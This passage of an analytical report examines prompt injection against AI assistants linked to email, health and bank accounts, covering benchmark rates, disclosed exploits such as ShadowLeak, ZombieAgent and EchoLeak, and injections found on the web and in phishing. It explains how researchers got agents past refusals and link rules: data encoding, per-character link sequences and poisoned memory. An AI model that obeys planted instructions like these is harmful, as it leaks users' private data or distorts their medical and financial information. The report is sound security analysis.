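The figures for Fable 5.1 in this table mostly describe Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a request trips the cyberattack classifier. Coding tasks often trip it, and in the first test Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or among 2,826 such requests in the second test. The combined figure is the right one for customers who run Fable 5.1 on code, because they get the fallback too. It probably overstates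 the danger for someone who has connected a mailbox, because fallbacks occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of tool-use runs on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Anthropic reasonably calls the second test a stress test with a highly permissive threat model, since a real attacker can't rehearse on the victim's exact task. But the attacker was also at a disadvantage because Gray Swan ran the first version unchanged against the new models, so it could not adjust to their weaknesses, unlike the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

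Anthropic ran a similar test with 14 scenarios on agents that operate a screen. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, with or without the probes.

### Zero successes in the browser

In Opus 5's July results, attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. This doesn't rule out some failures, although The Decoder's headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem. If 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about one time in 20.

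By September Anthropic was reporting results for a different set of 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in ten. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attacks succeeded against either model. One attack succeeded against the older Fable 5 with auto mode on, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, has no setting without safeguards because it always runs the probes.

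The zeros with auto mode are good results, but they come from a fixed set of attacks, which Anthropic's testers devised against Opus 4.7 and then applied to the newer models. The testers did not report results against a skilled attacker who studies auto mode and tries to get around it. Many of the 12 defences failed against that kind of attacker in 2025.

### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI trained its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the kind that threatens connected accounts, Sol's average failure rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times higher. Two other versions of GPT-5.6,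 Terra and Luna, had slightly lower rates of 3.32 and 2.94 per cent.

Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of the indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly resisted 99.79 per cent. That would mean the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. Outsiders can't readily compare either model's results with Anthropic's because each company chose its own scenarios and attacks.

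### What happens when attackers try again

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects another, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the rate reported for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success is 1.0 per cent after ten attempts, 9.5 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. For an inbox that receives one such attack every day, the chance is 31 per cent over a year.

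The formula predicts more successes than Gray Swan found:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts: formula | Ten attempts: reported | 15 attempts: formula | 15 attempts: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

For Fable 5.1, rounding explains most of the gap. Attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs (0.07 per cent), and from that value the formula gives the reported 0.7 and 1.0 per cent. This assumes that the one-attempt figure is a plain average over runs, which it may not be, because the per-run rates Anthropic gives for Fable 5 are about double that model's one-attempt figure of 0.6 per cent. Rounding can't explain the other gaps so easily. Even if Opus 5's one-attempt rate were 0.35 per cent, the lowest value that rounds to 0.4, the formula would give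 5.1 per cent after 15 attempts.

The larger cause is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the true success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all scenarios. When the probabilities differ and k is more than one, this average is always lower than the formula's result for the average p. For example, if attacks succeed half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average rate per attempt is 5 per cent, and the formula predicts a success rate of 99 per cent after 100 attempts. The true rate can never exceed 10 per cent, because attacks can succeed in only one of the ten scenarios.

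For older models, the formula overestimates how often attacks succeed over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a screen, one attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, where the formula would predict near certainty. The rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later screen test.

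An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula estimates, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The formula is therefore a rough guide for a few attempts but a poor one for many.

### One email to a million inboxes

If the attacker in the earlier example emailed a million inboxes instead of 100,000, they would expect 1,000 successes at a rate of 0.1 per cent, or 700 at the unrounded rate of 0.07 per cent.

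The actual number could be far from that expectation. The benchmark's rate is an average over many different attack texts, most of which never work on Fable 5.1, whereas the million recipients all get the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on the more robust Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. If one text in 500 worked half the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 0.1 per cent, but an email picked at random would have a 499 in 500 chance of compromising nobody and a 1 in 500 chance of compromising about half a million inboxes.

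Attackers can open their own account, test several hundred attack texts on it and send out the one that works. Anthropic points out that the provider might notice these tests. Real inboxes also vary far more than reruns of one scenario, so a text that worked in testing would succeed less often against them. Even so, long quiet periods with an occasional large incident seem more likely than a steady loss of one inbox in 1,000.

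### Why these are not production rates

Every run in these tests contains an attack, while most emails in ordinary use are harmless. The tests measure only how often attacks succeed, but the number of incidents in ordinary use also depends on how many malicious messages reach agents.

The tests also give attackers advantages they would not have in real life. Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario with no risk of having its account blocked, and Gray Swan had already trained it on those scenarios. Many of the figures are for models without the safeguards that customers get.

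Agents could be more vulnerable within a single turn than Dziemian and colleagues' rates suggest, although they describe those rates as an upper bound. Their participants had only three weeks, controlled one piece of text and could not follow up on the agent's reply. The count also excludes attacks that achieved the harmful action but left a visible clue, even though a data leak would harm the victim with or without one. TechRepublic is more cautious about OpenAI's percentages, noting that they measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments and not the probability of a breach in production.

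The rates are more useful for comparing results within one test than for predicting real-world losses. Anthropic can reasonably conclude that its probes help, because the same attacker did much worse against Fable 5.1 with the probes on. But a score of 1.0 per cent doesn't show that one customer in 100 will lose data.

### Few tests use health or financial records

These tests offer little evidence specific to patient portals or bank accounts. In the competition, 18 of the 41 scenarios involved tools like those a connector provides. These scenarios covered healthcare, finance, online shopping, home automation and software development, but the published breakdown by setting gives only one rate for the whole group. Anthropic also divides its results by how the agent works (coding, tools, screen or browser), not by the data it holds. Its most demanding test, which uses the stronger version of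 Shade, consists entirely of coding tasks. AgentDojo has a banking group, but it contains only 16 simulated tasks.

The kind of data an agent reads may affect how often attacks succeed, as well as how much is lost when they do. Medical records are full of legitimate instructions, such as dosages and referrals, so a planted instruction may be harder for an agent to recognise there than in a marketing email. This would have to be tested on medical records, because a general benchmark can't settle it.

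Most of these tests also check for a forbidden action, such as sending a file or approving a payment. Only two of the competition's 41 scenarios were scored on the agent's answer alone. In the other 39, an agent that read a planted note and told a patient that an abnormal result was normal would be scored as resisting the attack if it took no forbidden action.

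## Exploits and attacks on deployed assistants

Benchmarks test models in simulated accounts, often without the safeguards that customers get. Security researchers have also attacked released products, and since 2025 they have extracted private email from assistants made by Microsoft, OpenAI and Superhuman. These demonstrations prove that an attack can work on a real product, but they don't show whether criminals have used it. Evidence about criminals comes mostly from companies that scan web pages and email. These companies find instructions that attackers have planted, but they can seldom see what an agent did after reading them.

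### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it search the web in the same session, which gave it all three parts of Willison's trifecta. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers used a single email to make Deep Research leak data from an inbox.

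In the demonstration, the inbox held a message from a personnel department with an employee's full name and address. The attacker sent a second message that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring but also contained instructions for an assistant. An attacker can hide such instructions from human readers with tiny or white text. The attack took effect only when the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read both messages, took the name and address from the first, and followed the instructions in the second by opening a web page on the attacker's server with those details in the link. The user did not approve this web request and saw no sign of it.

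Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused to send the data out, both when given a plain instruction and when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. It also treated the attacker's link as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and read the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which helped them work out what was blocking each attempt. OpenAI's restrictions did not behave the same way every time, so the researchers told the agent to keep trying. They also had it encode the data first, on the pretext of security, so that the software making the request received only a string that looked meaningless. After that the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not give the number of tests. Counting the earlier failures would have lowered the average success rate, which is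 what benchmarks report, but those failures would not have protected anyone who received the final version.

Employers often inspect the traffic that leaves their network, monitor staff computers and restrict what browsers may load. Earlier leaks from assistants passed through the victim's browser, usually as a request for an image, so these controls had some chance of catching them. In ShadowLeak, the request went straight from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's without crossing the employer's network, so a firewall there could not inspect it. Radware adds that ChatGPT would load images only from a limited set of sites, while the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

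Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. The demonstration exposed only a name and an address, but Radware's advisory on ShadowLeak (2025) lists health information, legal strategy and passwords among the data at risk. Radware also argues that shared files, calendar invitations and chat messages could carry the instructions just as well. This is plausible because the agent reads all of them as text, but Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

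### ZombieAgent and the second fix

After the fix, ChatGPT would open links only exactly as it received them, without adding anything. This blocked ShadowLeak, which depended on writing the stolen data into the link. On 26 September, less than two months later, Radware reported a way round the rule.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker can give the agent a set of prebuilt links, each standing for one letter or digit. The agent opens them in the order that spells out the stolen text, and the attacker reads the text from the sequence of requests. The agent never alters a link, so it doesn't break OpenAI's rule against doing so. With 37 links, enough for the alphabet, the digits and a space, each request reveals one character, or a little over five bits of information. A 20-character name takes 20 requests. The rule still made theft slower, and an attacker would struggle to copy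 a long document this way.

Radware also made the attack persist across chats. ChatGPT can save facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. OpenAI had anticipated some of the risk, so a chat that had used connectors could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's links if they came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use connectors afterwards. The researchers put instructions in a file, and when the user shared it, ChatGPT saved two rules to memory. The first was to find a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

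In another test, the researchers altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice. This attack works without any data leaving the account, so restrictions on links don't prevent it.

In another version, the agent sent the attacker the addresses it found in the inbox, and the attacker's server mailed the same message to each of them. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a worm like this in 2023, although they expected the assistant itself to pass the message on.

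Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after Radware's first report. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI now stops the agent from opening links that come from emails, except well-known public ones. In OpenAI's terms, both fixes narrowed a "sink", the means by which data leaves. The "source" remained, because a stranger can still put text in front of the model and the model may still follow it. Patching one exploit therefore gives little assurance that data can't leave by another route.

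### Microsoft 365 Copilot, Superhuman and Codex

Some months before ShadowLeak, researchers at Aim Security found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. One email could make Copilot leak whatever data it had gathered to answer the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system, meaning the victim does not have to click on anything.

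Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions and removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, describes how one email got past both safeguards by combining several tricks that exploited gaps in each. The flaw received a critical severity score of 9.3, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything.

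The Superhuman attack described at the start used an exception in a safeguard. The email application blocked requests to unknown sites but allowed requests to Google's documents service, where anyone can create a form, so PromptArmor sent the stolen emails to a form of its own. Emails could also be sent out through the application's web search, because the agent could open any address, as in ShadowLeak. The attacker did not have to hide the instructions, because the attack worked without the victim opening the message.

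Superhuman received the report on a Friday night, acknowledged it the same day, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. PromptArmor rates this response among the best it has seen. In NIST's terms, Superhuman briefly avoided the risk while working to reduce it, though this took features away from paying customers. Radware's timelines include no comparable suspension by OpenAI in the weeks before either of its fixes.

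Three months after the Superhuman findings became public, PromptArmor reported almost the same leak in Codex, an OpenAI agent best known for writing code. When a user asked it to sort through email, Codex produced an image link that sent messages, including legal correspondence, financial planning and security notifications, to an attacker's Google form. The case is discouraging because this method of attack was already public and OpenAI had already published its own guidance on links that carry data out. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

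### The attacks of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks on agents that researchers reported in about ten days of July. The one most relevant to connected accounts affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude start reading the user's accounts.

Claude for Chrome comes with nine ready-made tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. A click on a particular button on Anthropic's website starts a task, but the extension does not check whether a person or a script made the click. The user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, unless they have switched on a mode called "Act without asking." The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension and confirmed the flaw.

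Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the attacker can only choose among prompts that Anthropic wrote, hidden text plays no part, and the victim must already have a malicious extension with access to Anthropic's site. The Hacker News describes how the attacker starts a reading task but not how the results would reach the attacker, so this is not a demonstrated theft like ShadowLeak. The flaw still matters because it appeared whichever Claude model the user had chosen, so a model that resisted every injection in a benchmark would still have carried out the task.

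Anthropic limited other extensions to the nine fixed tasks in May, as a partial fix for a flaw that another security firm, LayerX, had found in late April. The flaw, which LayerX named ClaudeBleed, let other extensions give Claude any instruction. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and would stay open until a complete fix. By 14 July Anthropic had released eight more versions without changing the vulnerable code, although Manifold says adding one line would block fake clicks.

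The difficulty of the fix therefore does not explain the delay. According to The Hacker News, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company was preparing a broader fix or had decided that the remaining risk did not justify one.

Another attack from that month passes false data off as trusted instead of giving the agent instructions. Forkast reports that the attack works on agents that number the elements of a web page in order, because an attacker can predict the numbers. ChatGPT Atlas was immune because it gives the elements random labels, a simple engineering measure that required no improvement in the model's judgment. Researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and a company called Largosoft reported the findings, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged.

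The table compares the main cases. Times run from the researchers' first report.

| Case | Data exposed | First report | Time to a fix | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Potentially anything Copilot had gathered from connected services | January 2025 | About 4 months | Patched it; said nobody had exploited it |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | A name and address from an email | 18 June 2025 | About 7 weeks | Patched it without notice; acknowledged it a month later |
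| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Emails, chats and saved memories | 26 September 2025 | 81 days | Restricted links that come from emails |
| Superhuman | Parts of over 40 emails, some financial, legal or medical | 5 December 2025 | 3 days to switch off; patches until 11 January 2026 | Acknowledged it the same day |
| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, a recent document and the calendar, if the task runs | 21 May 2026 | No patch after 54 days | Closed the report as covered by an earlier one |

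Several of the firms behind these findings sell protection against the attacks they describe. Radware, for example, writes that monitoring what agents do is far more effective against such attacks than cleaning hidden text out of emails, and its report ends with an invitation to try its monitoring product. This is a reason to discount such advice, along with the more dramatic language about severity. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger, because people with no stake in those sales confirmed them. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, The Hacker News read Claude for Chrome's code, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Superhuman changed their products.

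### Hidden instructions on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of known attacks. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and people checked the results.

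Much of what remained was pranks or marketing. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone, some asked them to recommend a business over its rivals, and others tried to keep them off their sites. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, but these were crude, and one was plainly an experiment by the site's author. Google found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and it did not report any case of an agent following the injected instructions.

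Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also omits most social media, any page behind a login, and private email, which is the channel that matters most for a connected inbox. A search for known phrases would also miss an attack in new wording, and ShadowLeak's email succeeded by sounding like office correspondence.

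Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published a more alarming survey in March, based on pages that the company's systems had scanned. It describes 12 cases. In four, the page contained instructions meant to make an agent spend the user's money on a subscription, a donation, running shoes or a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another page, a personal website, contained a request for a company's contact details. None of the 12 targeted medical records or a connected mailbox.

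Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively weaponising prompt injection, based on evidence of what they tried. The team had little view of which injections succeeded, so it graded each case by the attacker's intention. A hidden comment telling any AI that reads it to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent ever acted on it. The most elaborate page contained 24 attempts to make an automated advertising reviewer approve a scam. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of such a reviewer in a heading of its survey, but writes in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed system.

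The most common aim on the pages Unit 42 detected was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent). Attempts at unauthorised payments made up 6.2 per cent. More than a third of the injections were in plain view on the page. These proportions fit Google's finding of widespread experimentation and a few serious attempts, even though Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells filters against such pages and Google sells the agents that read them. Google's result is easier to trust in one respect, because anyone can search the same public archive, whereas only Palo Alto Networks can examine its own records.

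Some later reports describe organised fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns found by Zscaler, another security company. In one, the attackers posed as a source of software documentation to run a payment scam, and in the other they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both groups first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. That takes more effort than a prank, which suggests that the attackers expected some return, but it does not show that any agent paid.

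### Phishing emails written for two readers

Email is harder to survey than the web because only the companies that carry or filter it can read it in bulk. Mascellino's October 2026 report on a phishing campaign, for example, relied on information from the email security company Barracuda. The phishing message appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox and used a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. It also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants, so that if the recipient ignored the message, an assistant might still describe it as urgent or legitimate in a summary of the inbox.

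An attack like this only requires the agent to write one misleading sentence in a summary, which the user then acts on. Confirmation prompts would not help, because the agent does not send anything, open a link or take any other action that needs approval. CaMeL and FIDES would not help either, because they leave summaries open to distortion.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's bank details. It explains what these messages could lead an assistant to do, but does not say how common they were or identify any assistant that acted on one.

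Two weeks later, on 22 October, Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, observed a similar fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages, which impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and carried invoices for about $88,000, with a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and wrote mainly to its financial controllers, who can approve payments. The messages included a forged chain of earlier replies. They also hid an instruction for email agents in text too small to see and in characters that do not appear on screen.

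It is not known whether any agent followed that instruction. The fraud did not depend on an agent, because the invoice was meant to fool the controller in the usual way. Adding hidden text to a message takes a criminal almost no effort, so its presence is weak evidence that the trick works. But it does show that people who already commit invoice fraud now think some of their targets use agents.

This was a change from what Sublime had seen earlier in the year. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections the company found in real email were aimed at security tools. The attackers wanted an AI filter to judge a phishing message harmless, and the user's own assistant was not involved. In May, Sublime had described a related trick in which the sender pads a message with dull hidden text to mislead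 the filter. Luke Wescott, an engineer at the company, told IT Brew that the attackers were testing what they could get away with.

Counts of "prompt injection in email" can include attacks on filters, which do not put a connected account at risk in the way that ShadowLeak did. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack on an agent "direct" and an attack on a filter "indirect", while most researchers would call both indirect. Hidden characters in an email do not prove that it contains an injection. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters popularized by prompt injection research, but for a different purpose.

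### Whether anyone has lost data

Two published statements suggest that criminals have already stolen data through hijacked assistants, but neither is good evidence that a particular person lost health, financial or email data. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that thefts had occurred before OpenAI's fix. But an AI system wrote the entry, and Radware's detailed report mentions no victim. The entry may have mistaken Radware's demonstration for a crime. In eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, Pascal Geenens of Radware warns of a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". He cites no case, and Radware sells a product for that blind spot.

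Criminals' incentives could explain the lack of a confirmed victim in these reports. Google suggests that criminals weigh costs against benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. An attacker using something like ShadowLeak must find people who have connected a mailbox to an assistant and then wait for them to ask it the right kind of question, whereas ordinary phishing can target anyone with an email address. Google expects injection to become more attractive as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work.

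The other explanation is that thefts happen and nobody notices. A hijacked agent uses the access its user granted, so the mail provider's records show an authorised assistant reading the mailbox as usual. In ShadowLeak, nothing was visible to the user or on the employer's network. Only the AI company is likely to have a record of the page its agent opened, and that request looks much like the thousands of others that agents make while doing research.

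How much silence would prove depends on how often a theft comes to light. If each theft has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance that all of n thefts stay hidden is

(1 − d)^n.

If only one in 100 thefts ever becomes public, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 thefts would produce no public cases, while 1,000 thefts would almost certainly produce at least one. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and thefts within one campaign are not independent, since all of them may stay hidden for the same reason or come to light in the same investigation. Still, the calculation shows why a lack of public cases can be evidence against very large numbers of thefts but remain consistent with dozens or hundreds.

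The value of d also differs between kinds of harm. A fraudulent payment appears on a bank statement, and the victim has good reason to complain. If one such theft in five became public, the chance of 20 thefts all staying hidden would be only about 1 per cent. Copying an email leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. An assistant that omits an abnormal test result from a summary, or gives advice based on an altered medical history, may harm a patient who never suspects an attack. A lack of public reports is therefore fairly informative about stolen money, much less so about stolen emails, and barely informative about corrupted medical advice.

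Better evidence about whether attackers have used these exploits would have to come mainly from the AI companies. Once researchers have reported an exploit, the affected product's maker can search past activity for the same pattern, if it kept the records. Only a provider can give an assurance like Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. That statement is stronger evidence than a lack of reports from outsiders, but customers cannot check it, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so. Radware's two timelines show when OpenAI fixed each flaw, but not whether OpenAI looked for earlier victims.

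Laws that require companies to notify people after a leak take effect only once somebody discovers the leak, so they don't help people whose data leaks unnoticed. If an attacker used ShadowLeak to take someone's home address from their inbox, the victim might first notice a convincing scam letter months later and would have no particular reason to connect it with ChatGPT.

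## How AI companies decided to launch

AI companies rarely publish the internal documents in which someone signs off on a risk, so outsiders have to reconstruct the decisions from launch announcements, help pages, changelogs and system cards, all written by companies that want people to use the product. These sources include the date of each decision and often a stated reason, but not who accepted the remaining risk or how many leaked records the company would tolerate.

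OpenAI's health product makes the best case study, because the company launched it twice in 2026, with very different barriers around the data.

### ChatGPT Health as a separate space

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI began letting a small group of people from a waitlist use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a space that kept its conversations, files, connected apps and memories separate from the user's other chats. ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats in Health, such as a recent move to a new city, but health information never passed from Health into ordinary chats. If someone asked a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT suggested moving to Health for the extra protection.

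The space also kept most other tools away from the records. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for this first version, users could connect medical records and Apple Health only inside Health. Third-party apps were off there by default, even if the user had already connected them elsewhere, and each had to pass an additional security review. The six apps at launch were for things like fitness, groceries and hiking, and none was an email service. An attacker who emailed hidden instructions to a patient therefore had no direct way to get them to the model while it was reading that patient's records.

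The isolation had gaps. Health allowed web search and deep research, so the assistant could read strangers' web pages in the same session as a user's blood test results. An attack could also enter through context from ordinary chats, and Radware had already shown that an attacker could alter the medical history in ChatGPT's memory. But the design kept out email, which is the easiest way for a stranger to reach a particular person.

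### Opening the records to ordinary chats

OpenAI had planned to give all users access within weeks. The wider launch came on 23 July, more than six months later, by which time the company had dropped the separate space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that among people with access, more than 70 per cent of health-related conversations happened outside it. Someone looking for a recipe, for instance, might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy without having to move to another part of the app. From July, adults in the US on any personal plan, including the free one, could let ChatGPT use their records in any conversation.

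The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that a separate space did not suit how people ask about their health, but weaker evidence for the design that replaced it. It includes every health conversation, whether or not a medical record would have improved the answer, and it comes from people who were keen enough to join a waitlist.

It also has no bearing on whether health records should mix with other connectors. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* that users can combine health data with other apps and connectors in one conversation, with extra safeguards for sensitive actions. OpenAI could instead have allowed records in ordinary chats but blocked them in any chat that had already read an email, much like the one-way switch that Meta describes. Combining the data is useful to a patient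 who wants help answering a clinic's email about a test result, but it also supplies all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

### The safeguards that replaced the barrier

In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before it used connected health data to personalise an answer. The user could approve each request or turn the prompts off by always allowing access. Further safeguards checked that any sharing matched the user's request before ChatGPT took an action in another plugin (OpenAI's current name for a connector) that could disclose health data. OpenAI's example is sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. ChatGPT might also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI tests these safeguards with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but its announcement gives no results.

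The old barrier worked even if an attacker fooled the model, because the records were not in the chat. The new safeguards depend on someone's judgment at the moment of use. OpenAI does not explain whether a model or a fixed rule checks what is shared, but simple code could hardly decide whether an email "matches" a request.

The permission prompt probably improved security as well as privacy. If a hidden instruction directed ChatGPT to look for a diagnosis while it was sorting email, an unexpected request to use health data might have made the user suspicious. Anyone who had chosen to always allow access would not have received that warning.

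OpenAI kept this default for 53 days. On 14 September, new health connections began to follow the user's general setting for plugins, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Unless the user has changed it, that setting is "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use health data whenever it is relevant and ask only before a sensitive action. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time.

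In both cases, OpenAI cited users' habits as a reason to remove a safeguard. But people may switch off a repeated prompt because they find it tiresome, so their choice is poor evidence that they have weighed the risks it protects them from. Up to 30 per cent of users had kept the prompts, and new users who want them now have to find the setting.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving ChatGPT more ways to act without the user watching. Since 25 August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, although any step that needs approval waits for the user. An attacker can now start the agent by sending an email, whereas in ShadowLeak the attacker had to wait until the victim asked about their email.

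On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. At first they were available only on some of the more expensive plans, and were off by default for large organisations. On 2 December OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they were available to Plus subscribers worldwide and on by default for those organisations.

By the end of November, OpenAI was also bringing health data to dots, according to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The page describes parental controls over Health for linked teenagers' accounts, which suggests that the product is no longer only for adults. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. Under the policy on the help page, the user's general setting now determines whether OpenAI can train on those conversations.

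| | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use the records | Only in the Health space | Any chat | Any chat, and increasingly in dots |
| Asks before each use | No, but only within Health | Yes, unless the user turns this off | Not by default, except for sensitive actions |
| Other apps | Off by default, with extra security review | Usable in the same chat, with checks before they disclose health data | As in July |
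| Memories from health chats | Stay in Health | Can inform other chats | Can inform other chats |
| Training on chats that use the records | No | No | Depends on the user's general setting |

Users can still restore some of the old separation. Chats from the first version remain in a project with its own memory, and anyone can create a similar project. That keeps health memories out of other chats, but users have to know about the option and set it up.

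### Bank accounts in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a preview on 15 May for Pro subscribers in the US. Users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. OpenAI never put financial data in a separate space, so users can then ask about their money from any chat.

The main protection is the connection's limited access. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything in an account, so hidden instructions can't make it move money through this connection. The limit protects privacy much less, because a list of payments can reveal a salary, a divorce lawyer or fertility treatment.

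OpenAI said it would start with a smaller group to learn from real use. It extended the feature to Plus subscribers on 25 June, less than six weeks later, added credit reports in September and opened the feature to free users on 2 October. In its May announcement, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's default model scored 79 out of 100 on a test of answer quality developed with more than 50 finance professionals, but it gave no result for prompt injection.

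The timing suggests that competition mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* reports that Perplexity, a rival AI company, had connected its assistant to personal accounts through Plaid one day earlier. Products like these take months to build, so neither company was simply reacting to the other's announcement. But a company that holds back a connector until prompt injection is solved could wait indefinitely while its competitors sign up customers.

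### Copilot Health keeps its data apart

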